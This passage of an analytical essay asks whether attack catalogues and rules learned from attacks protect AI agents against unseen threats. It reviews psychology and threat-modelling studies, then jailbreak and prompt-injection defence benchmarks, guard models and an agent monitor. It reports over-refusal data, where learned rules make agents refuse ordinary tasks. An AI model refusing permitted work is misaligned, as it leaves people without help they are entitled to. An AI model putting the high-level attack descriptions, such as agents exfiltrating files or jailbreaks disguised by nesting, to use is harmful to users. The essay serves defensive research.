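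Output that scores highly may still include a good deal of padding. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) gives examples of output that only repeats common security knowledge. One tool, asked for threats, advised logging all login attempts, which is a defence. The researchers argue that a useful description is specific to the system, explains why the threat matters and proposes what to do about it.

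Language models therefore seem able to close much of the gap for common technical flaws, but the studies that use expert lists do not show that they can do so in general. The bank's flaws are unusually suitable for such a test because almost any bank would want to fix them. Many of the office's refusals depend on how one company works, which a model can't learn from a diagram.

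## How existing lists shape the search for new threats

Analysts usually start from an existing list of threats. The students who analysed the online newspaper had STRIDE's threat trees to work from, and anyone extending the office assistant's catalogue would probably read its six attacks first. Those attacks might remind the analyst of similar threats, but they might also make the catalogue look more complete than it is.

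### A car that won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which the three psychologists tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches.

The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches, with detailed causes under each, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two groups saw "pruned" trees missing three of the six main branches. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch on their tree. They were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

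Students who noticed the gaps in a pruned tree should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". The last row of the table shows how large that category should have been, based on estimates from students who saw the whole tree.

| Cause of the failure | Whole tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29 students) | Second pruned tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
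| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "All other problems" should be | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

With the first pruned tree, the students gave "all other problems" less than a third of the share it should have received. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see. A second study repeated the result and found that people with a pruned tree also gave the car a lower overall chance of failing. An incomplete list of attacks might similarly make an agent seem safer than it is.

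The psychologists repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 16 mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% of failures under "all other problems". Judging by the answers of 13 colleagues who saw the whole tree, the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh to me, because the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary increase and the students with the same tree only 16%, although both groups of mechanics were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, but still didn't fully correct for what was missing.

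### Why people overlook what is missing

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A diagram that names the battery makes battery failures easy to recall, while the label "all other problems" doesn't remind people of any particular failure.

The same habit affects judgements about causes of death. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Most people knew roughly which causes were the most and least common, but they thought murder killed about as many people as strokes, which kill about 11 times as many. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times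 as many people. Across all the causes, people's estimates closely tracked the number of deaths reported in the papers. Slovic and colleagues caution that people's existing worries may influence what editors print, rather than the reverse.

A company's record of past attacks is also selective, because it contains only the attacks that somebody noticed and thought worth recording. Research on floods suggests that relying on such a record can narrow the range of threats people worry about. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study by Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The managers there treated the size of recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

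Availability can also make people too cautious. When scientists publicly discussed the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories, the danger came to seem much more likely than the evidence suggested. A designer who reads a catalogue's vivid description of a rare attack might write a rule so broad that it blocks legitimate work. The fault-tree experiments didn't test this, because participants didn't have to write rules.

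*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared availability with two other possible explanations for the fault-tree results, ambiguity and credibility. Under the ambiguity explanation, a student might count a faulty ignition wire as a battery problem, so a larger figure for the battery wouldn't be an oversight. Under the credibility explanation, students might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity sometimes added to it, but they couldn't trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

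*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes another explanation, that people start by giving every category an equal share and then don't adjust enough. Each category starts at about 14% when there are seven and 25% when there are four. Pruning three branches therefore raises the starting point for "all other problems" by only 11 percentage points, but the students needed to add 39. Fox and Clemen found this bias even among leading experts in decision analysis, though it was weaker in people who knew more about the subject. They argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for it.

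Starting from equal shares would also explain another result from 1978. In *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. The way a catalogue groups its attacks could therefore affect how analysts see the risks. If the office's catalogue gave each of the three password attacks its own heading but put everything about contracts under "other", an analyst who remembered contracts might still give them too little attention.

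In a more recent study, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich had published in 2003. With 603 American participants, they mostly reproduced the original results, but the equal-shares effect was weaker. These experiments changed the wording of a question instead of pruning a tree. For example, people may give a higher probability when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week than when asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for the result of the one experiment in which people had to choose between two options instead of estimating a probability. There is therefore better evidence that a list affects what analysts believe than that it affects their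 decisions.

Asking people to think of causes that the list leaves out can backfire, according to *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. People asked for more causes of failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. In further experiments, people who knew little about the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. If this applies to security, a manager who asks inexperienced staff for ten threats outside the catalogue might leave them more confident that the catalogue is complete.

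### Catalogues for air traffic control

Estimating how much is missing from a list is a different task from finding the missing items. Analysts who think a catalogue is nearly complete have less reason to keep searching, but we can't use the share they give to "all other problems" to predict how many threats they would find.

Experiments with air traffic management professionals are closer to real threat analysis. In *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2023) began by interviewing 20 practitioners with an average of seven years' experience in risk assessment. One wanted a comprehensive catalogue that people could start from and add to. Another preferred to brainstorm first and then check the catalogue for omissions, and a colleague agreed. The researchers concluded that novices probably use catalogues to find threats,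 while experts mainly use them to check their own ideas and to share a vocabulary.

They then asked 18 master's students and 15 professionals to analyse a plan for remotely operated control towers, in which controllers direct aircraft at one or more distant airports through cameras and other sensors. Participants had to identify threats and propose security controls, the measures that reduce them. Those with a catalogue got one of two:

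- A catalogue made for air traffic management, with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages.
- A general catalogue from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages.

Independent experts from industry rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A 4 required the threats to be specific to the remote tower, and a 5 required them to be significant as well.

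The five pairs of students with the specialised catalogue averaged 3.33 for their threats, and the four pairs with the general one averaged 3.08. The difference was not significant, but the students considered the specialised catalogue more useful. These results only partly supported Labunets and colleagues' prediction that the specialised catalogue would improve both the quality of novices' work and their opinion of the catalogue. Because no students worked without a catalogue, the experiment can't show whether having one helped them.

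The professionals worked alone, and some had no catalogue.

| Professionals | Number | Mean rating for threats | Mean rating for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| With security knowledge and a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| With security knowledge, without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Without security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Among people with security knowledge, who might seem to need a catalogue least, those with one got much better ratings. The differences were statistically significant even with only nine people, and they are the best evidence here in favour of lists. However, the group with a catalogue didn't rate the method as more useful or easier to use.

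Labunets and colleagues also tested whether a catalogue could make up for a lack of security knowledge. Professionals with a catalogue but no security knowledge scored slightly lower than security experts without a catalogue, but the groups were too small to show either that they differed or that they performed equally well.

An earlier paper, *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), gives a more optimistic answer. It reports that non-experts with catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without them. Both papers appear to describe the same experiment, but the later one is more careful, because failing to find a difference between two small groups doesn't show that they are equal. In the later paper, Labunets and colleagues tested separately for equivalence,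 which they defined as true averages within 0.7 points of each other, and the data did not show that the groups were that close.

None of these ratings shows whether a catalogue discourages people from looking beyond it. Labunets and colleagues did not count threats, because participants with a catalogue could have copied many of them, relevant or not. They also didn't score new threats separately from those in a catalogue, so a professional who chose five suitable threats from the catalogue could have earned the same rating as one who thought of five equally suitable threats that weren't in it.

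Some participants' comments suggest a narrow search. A professional without a catalogue noticed that people nearby were getting lost in the general one and "always came with the same two or three items". Someone with the specialised catalogue reported reading only the titles and still producing enough content. These comments could reflect design fixation, the tendency to reuse features of examples one has seen even when they don't suit the new problem, or people lost in a 2,500-page catalogue may have repeated the few items they could find. To test for fixation, researchers would have to count how often people used the features of particular examples, and compare those who had seen the examples with those who hadn't. This experiment did not make that comparison.

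### When a list helps despite narrowing the search

The fault-tree results can also support the use of lists. Students with the whole tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students whose tree left these out attributed only 14% to all causes missing from their diagram. Naming the three branches therefore made people take them into account. The security experts in the study by De Gramatica and colleagues likewise valued catalogues partly for checking that they had forgotten nothing.

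A list can therefore be worth having even if it stops people from looking any further. Take again a list with threats for 30 of the office designer's 40 refusals. Without the list, an analyst has a 40% chance of finding each of the 40 threats, and so finds 16 on average. With the list, the chance rises to 80% for each of the 30 listed threats. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the analyst then looks for no others, the average is 24.

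The advantage disappears when several people work on the same problem. If n analysts search independently and combine their results, then on average

threats found without the list = 40 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

threats found with the list = 30 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The last column of the table shows the results if each analyst first searches without the list, then goes through it with an 80% chance of catching each listed threat they missed. Each analyst then misses a listed threat with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and an unlisted one with probability 0.6.

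| Analysts | Without the list | List from the start | Search first, then the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 26 | 29 | 36 |
| 3 | 31 | 30 | 38 |

Three analysts without the list find slightly more threats than three who start with it, because everyone who starts with the list misses the same ten. Adding analysts can't help with those ten unless somebody looks beyond the list, and if the list is public, attackers can see what it leaves out. The probabilities are invented, and real analysts' searches would overlap more than this calculation assumes, so it could take many more analysts before the list stops helping.

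Brainstorming before opening the catalogue gives the best results in the table, which supports the practitioners who preferred that order. However, part of the improvement comes from searching twice instead of once, so a fair test would have to give every group the same amount of time. The order may also matter less for novices, who might find very little without a list.

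## Experiments with agent policies learned from attacks

Human analysts bring their own sense of a system's purpose to a list of attacks. A language model can also write rules from such a list, which allows a more direct test of how well the rules generalise. The experimenter gives a model some attacks, puts the resulting rules into an agent's instructions and then tries attacks that the model never saw. Several groups have recently run such tests.

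### Fitting attacks into 10,000 characters

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, studied coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They took their attacks from RedCode, a public benchmark with 27 classes of harmful action, such as reading a sensitive file and sending its contents to an outside address. Each class has 30 cases, and each case comes in four versions with the same aim, from finished code to a one-paragraph summary. They used half of the material to make the rules and the other half to test them.

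A language model writes the rules from one of two sources. It can read the text of each attack and note what a check could have spotted, such as a protected folder or a suspicious sequence of steps. Or it can read records of an undefended agent carrying out harmful requests and work out why the agent complied. Rules from attack texts mostly list technical signs, while rules from recorded failures mostly describe intentions and excuses. For example, one rule from the recorded failures is that a program that sends out a sensitive file isn't harmless just because it's called a "generic" upload tool.

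The rules can take up at most 10,000 characters, because they stay in the agent's instructions for the whole session. The model works through its notes in batches of 2,000 characters, rewriting the rules each time to include the new material, and the program cuts off anything over the limit. The process stops early once the rules reach 9,000 characters. A fixed preamble, which doesn't count towards the limit, tells the agent to refuse harmful requests completely instead of running a "safe" version of them.

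A single set of rules covering all 27 classes of attack has room for about 370 characters per class. Averaged over six models, attacks succeeded 67.4% of the time without a defence and 43.6% of the time with a single set of rules derived from attack texts. The average was 14.5% when each agent had rules for only the class of attack it was about to face, but few designers know that class in advance.

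Lack of space explains only part of this difference. Wu and colleagues also sorted the classes into four related groups and wrote one set of rules for each group, which brought attack success down to 36.2%. They then pasted together the rules for the individual classes in each group and cut the result to the same length. Attack success fell to 26.5%, though with only six models the difference was not statistically significant. The rewriting had probably discarded useful details that would have fitted. An attack can therefore be in the catalogue and still get past the rules that a model writes from it.

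### Testing on a missing class

In the test most relevant to recovering intent, Wu and colleagues left out one class of attacks when making the rules, then attacked the agent with that class. They did this with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Rules and test | Rules from attack texts | Rules from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 79.0% | 79.0% |
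| Rules for all classes, tested on those classes | 34.1% | 52.7% |
| Rules made without one class, tested on that class | 43.9% | not given |
| Rules for one group of classes, tested on that group | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Rules for one group of classes, tested on other groups | 44.8% | 53.0% |

Wu and colleagues don't say which kind of rule the held-out figure of 43.9% is for, but they discuss it alongside figures for attack texts only, so it very probably belongs in that column. If it belonged in the other column, leaving a class out of the catalogue would have made the agent safer against that class, which would be strange.

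On this reading, the rules reduced attack success by 44.9 percentage points on covered classes and by 35.1 points on the missing class, so about 78% of the protection carried over. The results are similar in the last two rows, which are clearly labelled. Outside their own group of classes, rules from attack texts kept 81% of their effect and rules from recorded failures kept 66%. On this model, descriptions of bad intentions carried over to new classes less well than lists of technical signs, though the opposite might seem likelier.

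This is good evidence that rules can stop attacks other than the ones they were learned from. But the protection is far from adequate, since more than two in five attacks from the missing class succeeded.

Other held-out tests have produced higher figures, probably because their classes have more in common. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Trained on three families of attack and tested on a fourth, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so the held-out family was not really a new kind of threat. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested agents connected to business software. A detector trained on two of its three types of attack caught 82% to 89% of the third, compared with 99.2% in the main test. The paper attributes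 the detector's success on the unseen type to surface markers that the types share.

The result of a held-out test therefore depends on which attacks the experimenter holds out. If the journalist's attack is left out of the office assistant's catalogue, the remaining payroll attacks, by a supplier and an unknown outside address, could still lead to a ban on sending payroll files outside the company, which would stop the journalist. But if all three password attacks are left out, the same method of writing rules fails, because the payroll attacks give no reason to protect password lists.

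This may also explain why *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) states that an attack in a new form matches none of the accumulated rules. Wu and colleagues' results contradict that as a general claim if every class of attack missing from the list counts as new. The claim is more plausible for attacks that share neither a goal nor a form with any listed attack.

A larger and more recent catalogue should leave fewer classes out. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) collected threats from research papers and security reports, turned them into tasks, and used records of what agents did to train guard models, separate models that check for unsafe requests or behaviour. On an outside benchmark, with an agent running on GPT-5.5, the trained guards averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for existing ones.

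The improvement is real, but accuracy is a misleading measure here because most of the runs were harmful. The published scores for one of the new guards imply 195 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones, so a guard that flagged every run would have been 74% accurate. The new guard missed 14 of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 32 of the harmless ones.

### What the model already knew

When rules transfer to a missing class, the model may have learned something general from the catalogue, or the rules may only have prompted it to apply an idea of harm it already had from training. Even without a defence, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 9.9% of the harmful requests to take action.

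Wu and colleagues tested the rules for single classes with and without the fixed preamble, which could itself protect the agent because it tells the agent to refuse harmful requests and leaves the agent to decide what is harmful. Removing the preamble slightly lowered attack success, from 6.0% to 5.3% for rules from attack texts and from 3.8% to 2.2% for rules from recorded failures. They conclude that the rules account for nearly all of the protection.

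That is a fair conclusion for attacks in the catalogue, but the test doesn't show why rules transfer. It covered only the attack classes that the rules were written for, and no agent had the preamble without any rules. Removing the preamble also left some general instructions in place, because the prompt for writing the rules requires them to include their own refusal section. Finding out whether the preamble or the specific rules explain the transfer would require attacking agents with a held-out class, with some given only the preamble and others only the specific rules.

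Indirect evidence suggests that much of a model's ability to recognise misbehaviour comes from what it already knows. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model that monitors agents for misbehaviour and has examples in its instructions. When the researchers removed every example of one class of misbehaviour, the model's score for intervening early in that class fell by only 0.02 on average. It could evidently recognise most of these cases without examples.

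In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called Self-Reminder, which adds a general reminder to behave responsibly and uses no catalogue of attacks. The reminder cut the success rate of one jailbreaking technique (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training) from 91.9% to 39.4%. It didn't help against two techniques that disguise a request by nesting it in other instructions or scrambling its characters. A model can therefore use its idea of harm only if it can tell what it is being asked to do, and a catalogue may help by describing the disguises.

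*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) separates the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. Slater's system starts without rules. GPT-4o checks each reply before the user sees it, and if it finds a harmful one, another model writes a filter to block similar requests earlier. After 260 harmful prompts, the system had 159 filters. Slater then froze the filters and tested the system on 260 new prompts from the same dataset. The filters stopped 178 of these (68.5%), and GPT-4o caught all but one of the rest. Only 45 of the 159 filters blocked any of the new prompts.

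Slater points out that GPT-4o can already recognise harmful requests, so the system learns which filters can catch them faster and more cheaply, not what harm is. The test also used an apparently random mixture of prompts from one source instead of a held-out class, so the 68.5% is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar threats.

For agents that might write malware, a model's general idea of harm is a good substitute for the designer's intentions, because nearly every designer would want malware refused. It is much less useful for an office agent, because a model can't infer from it that contracts may go to the outside accountant but not to the payroll office. Most of these benchmarks test harms that almost everyone would object to, so even a perfect score would not show that rules learned from attacks can recover a particular company's intentions.

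### Learning from each new failure

A catalogue can change over time. After each harmful run, the system that Le and colleagues built compares a new rule with similar ones in its library before adding it. It can merge duplicates or put related rules under a more general one, which also covers variations that none of the specific rules do. For each task, the agent gets only three rules, with no more than two from the same family, plus the general rules above them.

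Generalising in this way makes a measurable difference. Le and colleagues added the parts of the defence one at a time while attacking an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The attacks came from two programs that revise their prompts in response to the agent's answers.

| What the agent receives | Success of AutoDAN-Turbo | Success of X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Records of similar past attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
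| Rules written from those attacks | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules organised into families | 17.8% | 7.8% |

The records alone helped a lot, but rules that left out the details of individual attacks worked better. This supports the idea that a set of attacks contains some information about what the designer wants, beyond the attacks themselves, at least when a capable model interprets it.

Le and colleagues also tested whether the library remains useful when it stops growing. They let it learn from attacks with 100 different harmful goals, froze it, and let X-Teaming continue attacking an agent running on GLM-5.2. Cumulative attack success was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with a library that kept learning. The frozen library therefore achieved 10 of the 14 percentage points of reduction achieved by the library that kept learning.

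The attacker in this experiment adapted, but it could change only its wording and strategy. The benchmark supplied its goals, and the same attacking program ran before and after the freeze. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a ban on one kind of harm leads attackers to choose another.

Le and colleagues warn that the system may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from past failures. The library may have no suitable rule, or the system may fail to look up or apply a rule that would have helped. A larger library is more likely to contain a suitable rule, but the system must then choose from more rules, and it can add only a few to each task.

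Learning from failures also means that some attacks must succeed first. In one run of AutoDAN-Turbo with 100 harmful goals, 10 attacks succeeded, the earliest while the library was still empty. This may be acceptable in a test environment, or if the designer fills the library from recorded attacks before using the agent, which the system allows. It would be a poor approach if the office assistant had to send out a password list before the system learned that it shouldn't.

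*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses broader feedback, treating failed tasks as well as successful attacks as problems to fix. Its system changes what an agent sees and which of its actions go through. It covers harmful instructions from the user, outside content such as web pages, the agent's memory and its add-on tools. In tests, between 1.0% and 15.4% of attacks succeeded, depending on the source, and the agent scored 91.9% to 95.0% on ordinary tasks. The test attacks were new, but all four sources had been used in learning, so these tests did not hold out a class of attack either.

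Continued learning seems to help with unfamiliar techniques once they arrive. Choi and colleagues exposed their system to 12 streams of attacks, each using a technique left out of its initial training. Learning during the stream improved the system's combined score for blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones in 11 of the 12 cases. Adapting to a new technique after seeing it is useful, but it is different from having inferred the right rule beforehand.

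### The cost to legitimate work

Any of these systems could stop more attacks by refusing more requests. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave their agents 731 ordinary programming tasks. Agents given rules from attack texts refused an average of 0.14% of the tasks on safety grounds. The test covered only the agents' first responses, so it did not show whether they could still finish the tasks.

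Rules learned from recorded failures were riskier than those learned from attack texts. On one model, the failure-based rules for a group of insecure-code classes made the model refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% for the corresponding rules from attack texts. Ordinary programming tasks can easily match a broad description of suspicious intent, but they rarely contain the specific signs learned from attack texts.

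Ordinary programming tasks are also a fairly easy test, because few of them look like attacks. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, includes harmless counterparts that are closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Le and colleagues built a library of 14 rules from 11 harmful runs on this benchmark, then tested it unchanged on the harmless tasks. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the agent's score for useful work fell from 66.9% to 64.7%.

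The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the library kept learning during the harmless tasks. Some of these tasks had a legitimate goal but included a step that looked harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled such runs harmful, and the system wrote rules that then blocked similar legitimate tasks. In effect, the judge had added intended behaviour to the catalogue of attacks. More experience made the policy worse in these cases because the system could not detect the mistake.

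Choi and colleagues argue that this sort of over-refusal comes from storing only what to block. Their system pairs every attack with a harmless request that resembles it, and records both when to block and when to allow. For example, its entry on using a fictional story to get details about weapons also allows requests to brainstorm safety measures. On AgentHarm, the system refused 7% to 14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28% to 53% for other systems that learn from stored attacks and up to 85% for guards with fixed rules or training.

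These systems differ in other ways too, so the pairing may not explain the whole gap. But the result fits the formal argument that attacks alone can never show where a ban should stop. An experiment in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) also fits that argument. Researchers showed agents a series of past refusals and then gave them ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none. The effect varied a lot between models, and one version of Qwen3 reached only 0.8%.

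Recent tests of guard models also show large differences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences on harmless prompts and counted unanswered prompts as refusals. Some of the prompts came from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. *PGuard* (2026) used OR-Bench, real traffic and XSTest, whose safe prompts contain sensitive wording. Slater tested Llama Guard 4, a widely used guard, on safe user requests.

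| Test | Defence | Harmless requests | Share refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | Llama Guard 4 | 520 safe user requests | 43% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Guard model | 100 matched prompts | 26% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Guard model | 400 from OR-Bench | 35% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Instruction that encourages refusal | 400 from OR-Bench | 86% |
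| *PGuard* | Its best version for checking requests | XSTest and OR-Bench | 6% |
| *PGuard* | Its various versions | Real text requests | 4% to 5% |

The percentages depend heavily on which harmless requests the researchers chose, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. A 5% false-positive rate on real traffic could also be worse in practice than a 35% rate on OR-Bench, because real users rarely send requests as awkward as the benchmark's but send a great many ordinary ones.

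*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared defences and found that those using rule-based checks were the most prone to over-refusal, especially on ambiguous but safe prompts. It also found that the same defence could behave very differently on different models. A designer who derives rules from attacks therefore needs to measure refusals again after changing the model, even if the rules stay the same.

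### Complete coverage by construction

A policy with a rule for every listed risk is easy to produce. In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) give a language model the existing rules and a list of risky behaviours, and it writes new rules for any risks the existing ones don't address. It also maps each risk to the rules that cover it and lists any uncovered risks. Cong and colleagues accept the result only when that list is empty.

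This procedure is used to prepare a benchmark and isn't presented as a way to discover what a company wants. It is still a useful example because its coverage is complete by construction, so a result of 100% shows only that the procedure has finished.

In the office, the procedure could finish with the policy that Valiant's method produced, which bans sending password lists to anyone and payroll files outside the company. This policy accounts for all six attacks, so the list of uncovered risks is empty, but it covers only 17 of the designer's 40 refusals. The procedure could not add a rule about contracts, because every new rule must come from a listed risk.

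Having a rule for each risk also doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply it correctly. Cong and colleagues test this with 100 risky tasks in which the final action looks routine, each paired with a harmless version that ends with the same action. In one pair, an agent prepares a customer review for a marketing partner and submits a form. The form combines details that identify individual customers with their purchase histories in the risky version, but contains only totals and other approved information in the harmless one.

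A check that uses only the name of the final action, "submit form", has to treat the two versions alike, so it gets exactly one of them right in every such pair, whether it blocks the action or allows it. These pairs prevent a defence from scoring well by blocking everything that resembles an attack.

When Cong and colleagues gave a checker only the policies and the final action, including its visible content, it flagged 9% of the violations. A second checker also received the earlier steps and worked out facts such as where the data came from and whether anyone had approved the action. It flagged 96% of the violations and allowed 94% of their benign counterparts. Among existing defences, keyword filters and rules for individual steps stopped none of these violations, and the best defence failed to stop 39%.

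The researchers designed the tasks to look harmless at the final step, so 9% does not estimate the share of violations such a checker would catch in normal use. The result does show that a complete list of rules can be almost useless if the checker has no access to the facts the rules depend on.

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) encountered a similar limit when writing rules by hand. Extra rules for cloud software raised accuracy on new cases from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change in three categories, including databases and software suppliers. Yang argues that these categories contain harmful and harmless actions that look the same, such as retrieving a secret key to steal it or to fix a fault, so no rule can distinguish them. Language models that judged each action in context were about 84% accurate on the same cases.

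Yang's argument holds for rules that can check only what the two actions have in common. In some of Yang's examples, the two actions send data to different places, so a rule that checks the destination could tell them apart. Similarly, in the office, the supplier's request for a payroll file closely resembles the outside accountant's, and a rule can tell them apart only if it can check who the accountant is.

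## What attack catalogues miss in the field

In an experiment, researchers choose which attacks to withhold from the rules' author, but in the field new attacks appear whenever somebody invents one. Companies have protected their networks for decades with rules made from known attacks, so there are measurements of how well such rules work against later attacks.

### Old rules and new attacks

Snort and Suricata are programs that inspect network traffic. Many of their rules, also called signatures, describe a sign of a known attack, such as a characteristic sequence of bytes. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) notes that both often serve as core detection engines in large modern systems.

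Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the common claim that signatures cannot detect zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the rule writers did not know about. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set, which *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (2022) dates to November 2006.

| Attacks | Number | Mean detection rate |
|---|---|---|
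| Theoretically known to the authors of the rules | 173 | 54% |
| Newer than the rules | 183 | 17% |

Old rules can therefore catch new attacks, but at about a third of the rate for known ones. Holm also examined how Snort caught the new attacks, how prone the successful rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them. Allowing for these weaknesses, Holm conservatively estimated the detection rate at 8.2%, or about 15 of the 183 new attacks.

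Snort caught some of the new attacks because they requested files or commands already known to be sensitive. A rule that flags such requests protects what the attacker is after, so it can work whatever trick the attacker uses. In the office, a ban on sending out password lists has the same advantage over a rule about callers who claim to be from the IT desk.

Snort's rule writers "quite often" found that an old rule covered a new problem, Esler (2013) reports in *Zero day attack protection*, a message to Snort's mailing list from an employee of the company behind it. They then just added a reference to the old rule. Esler gives no figures, but Holm's 17% suggests that old rules were far from usually covering new problems.

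Snort also missed 46% of the attacks that its rule writers could have known about. An attack can be public for years without anyone writing a working rule for it.

Holm's figures are old, but later rule sets also left large gaps. In a test with 1,143 exploit attempts and rule sets from 2011 to 2019, the default rules from two suppliers raised top-priority alerts for 39% and 31% of the attempts. Whether an exploit was already public helped predict whether Snort would detect it. The two percentages combine old and new attacks, so they don't show whether detection of new ones has improved.

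Rules that a language model interprets may generalise better than byte patterns like Snort's. When Wu and colleagues held out a class of attack, about 78% of the protection carried over to it. In Holm's study, Snort's detection rate for new attacks was 31% of its rate for known ones. The comparison is loose because Holm separated attacks by date rather than by class.

*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviews documented incidents from 20 years and finds that they arose from undisclosed vulnerabilities, not from attackers behaving in new ways. Many machine-learning detectors look for novel behaviour, so the review warns that tests of these detectors may overstate how well they would catch real zero-day attacks. *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* raises a related doubt about experiments that hold out some attacks from a single dataset, since the held-out attacks may not be very different from the rest.

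Signatures can also flag harmless traffic that resembles an attack. *How It's Made* (2026), a study of how engineers write detection rules, cites earlier research suggesting that a minority of rules cause most alerts. Security teams commonly switch off troublesome rules, and reports of false alarms do not often lead to better ones. Switching a rule off ends its false alarms, but the attack it was written to catch can then get through again.

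### How the public catalogues change

An agent's designer can start from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' behaviour. In both, a tactic is something an attacker tries to achieve, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way to achieve it.

ATLAS has grown quickly. The figures below come from MITRE's launch notes (2021), *Updates* (2025) and data file (2026).

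| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| Autumn 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | not given |

Some of the growth comes from new kinds of target, so attackers did not necessarily invent 71 techniques in those five years. For example, the autumn 2025 version added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory, which work only on agents that have one. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE found techniques new to ATLAS when it analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. A catalogue that was complete for chatbots would have become incomplete when companies connected them to tools.

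ATLAS's maintainers know that the list dates quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has a new release every month. The paper calls ATLAS the "definitive knowledge base" in its field, while MITRE's fact sheet calls it a "living" one. The two descriptions are compatible if "definitive" means the best list currently available.

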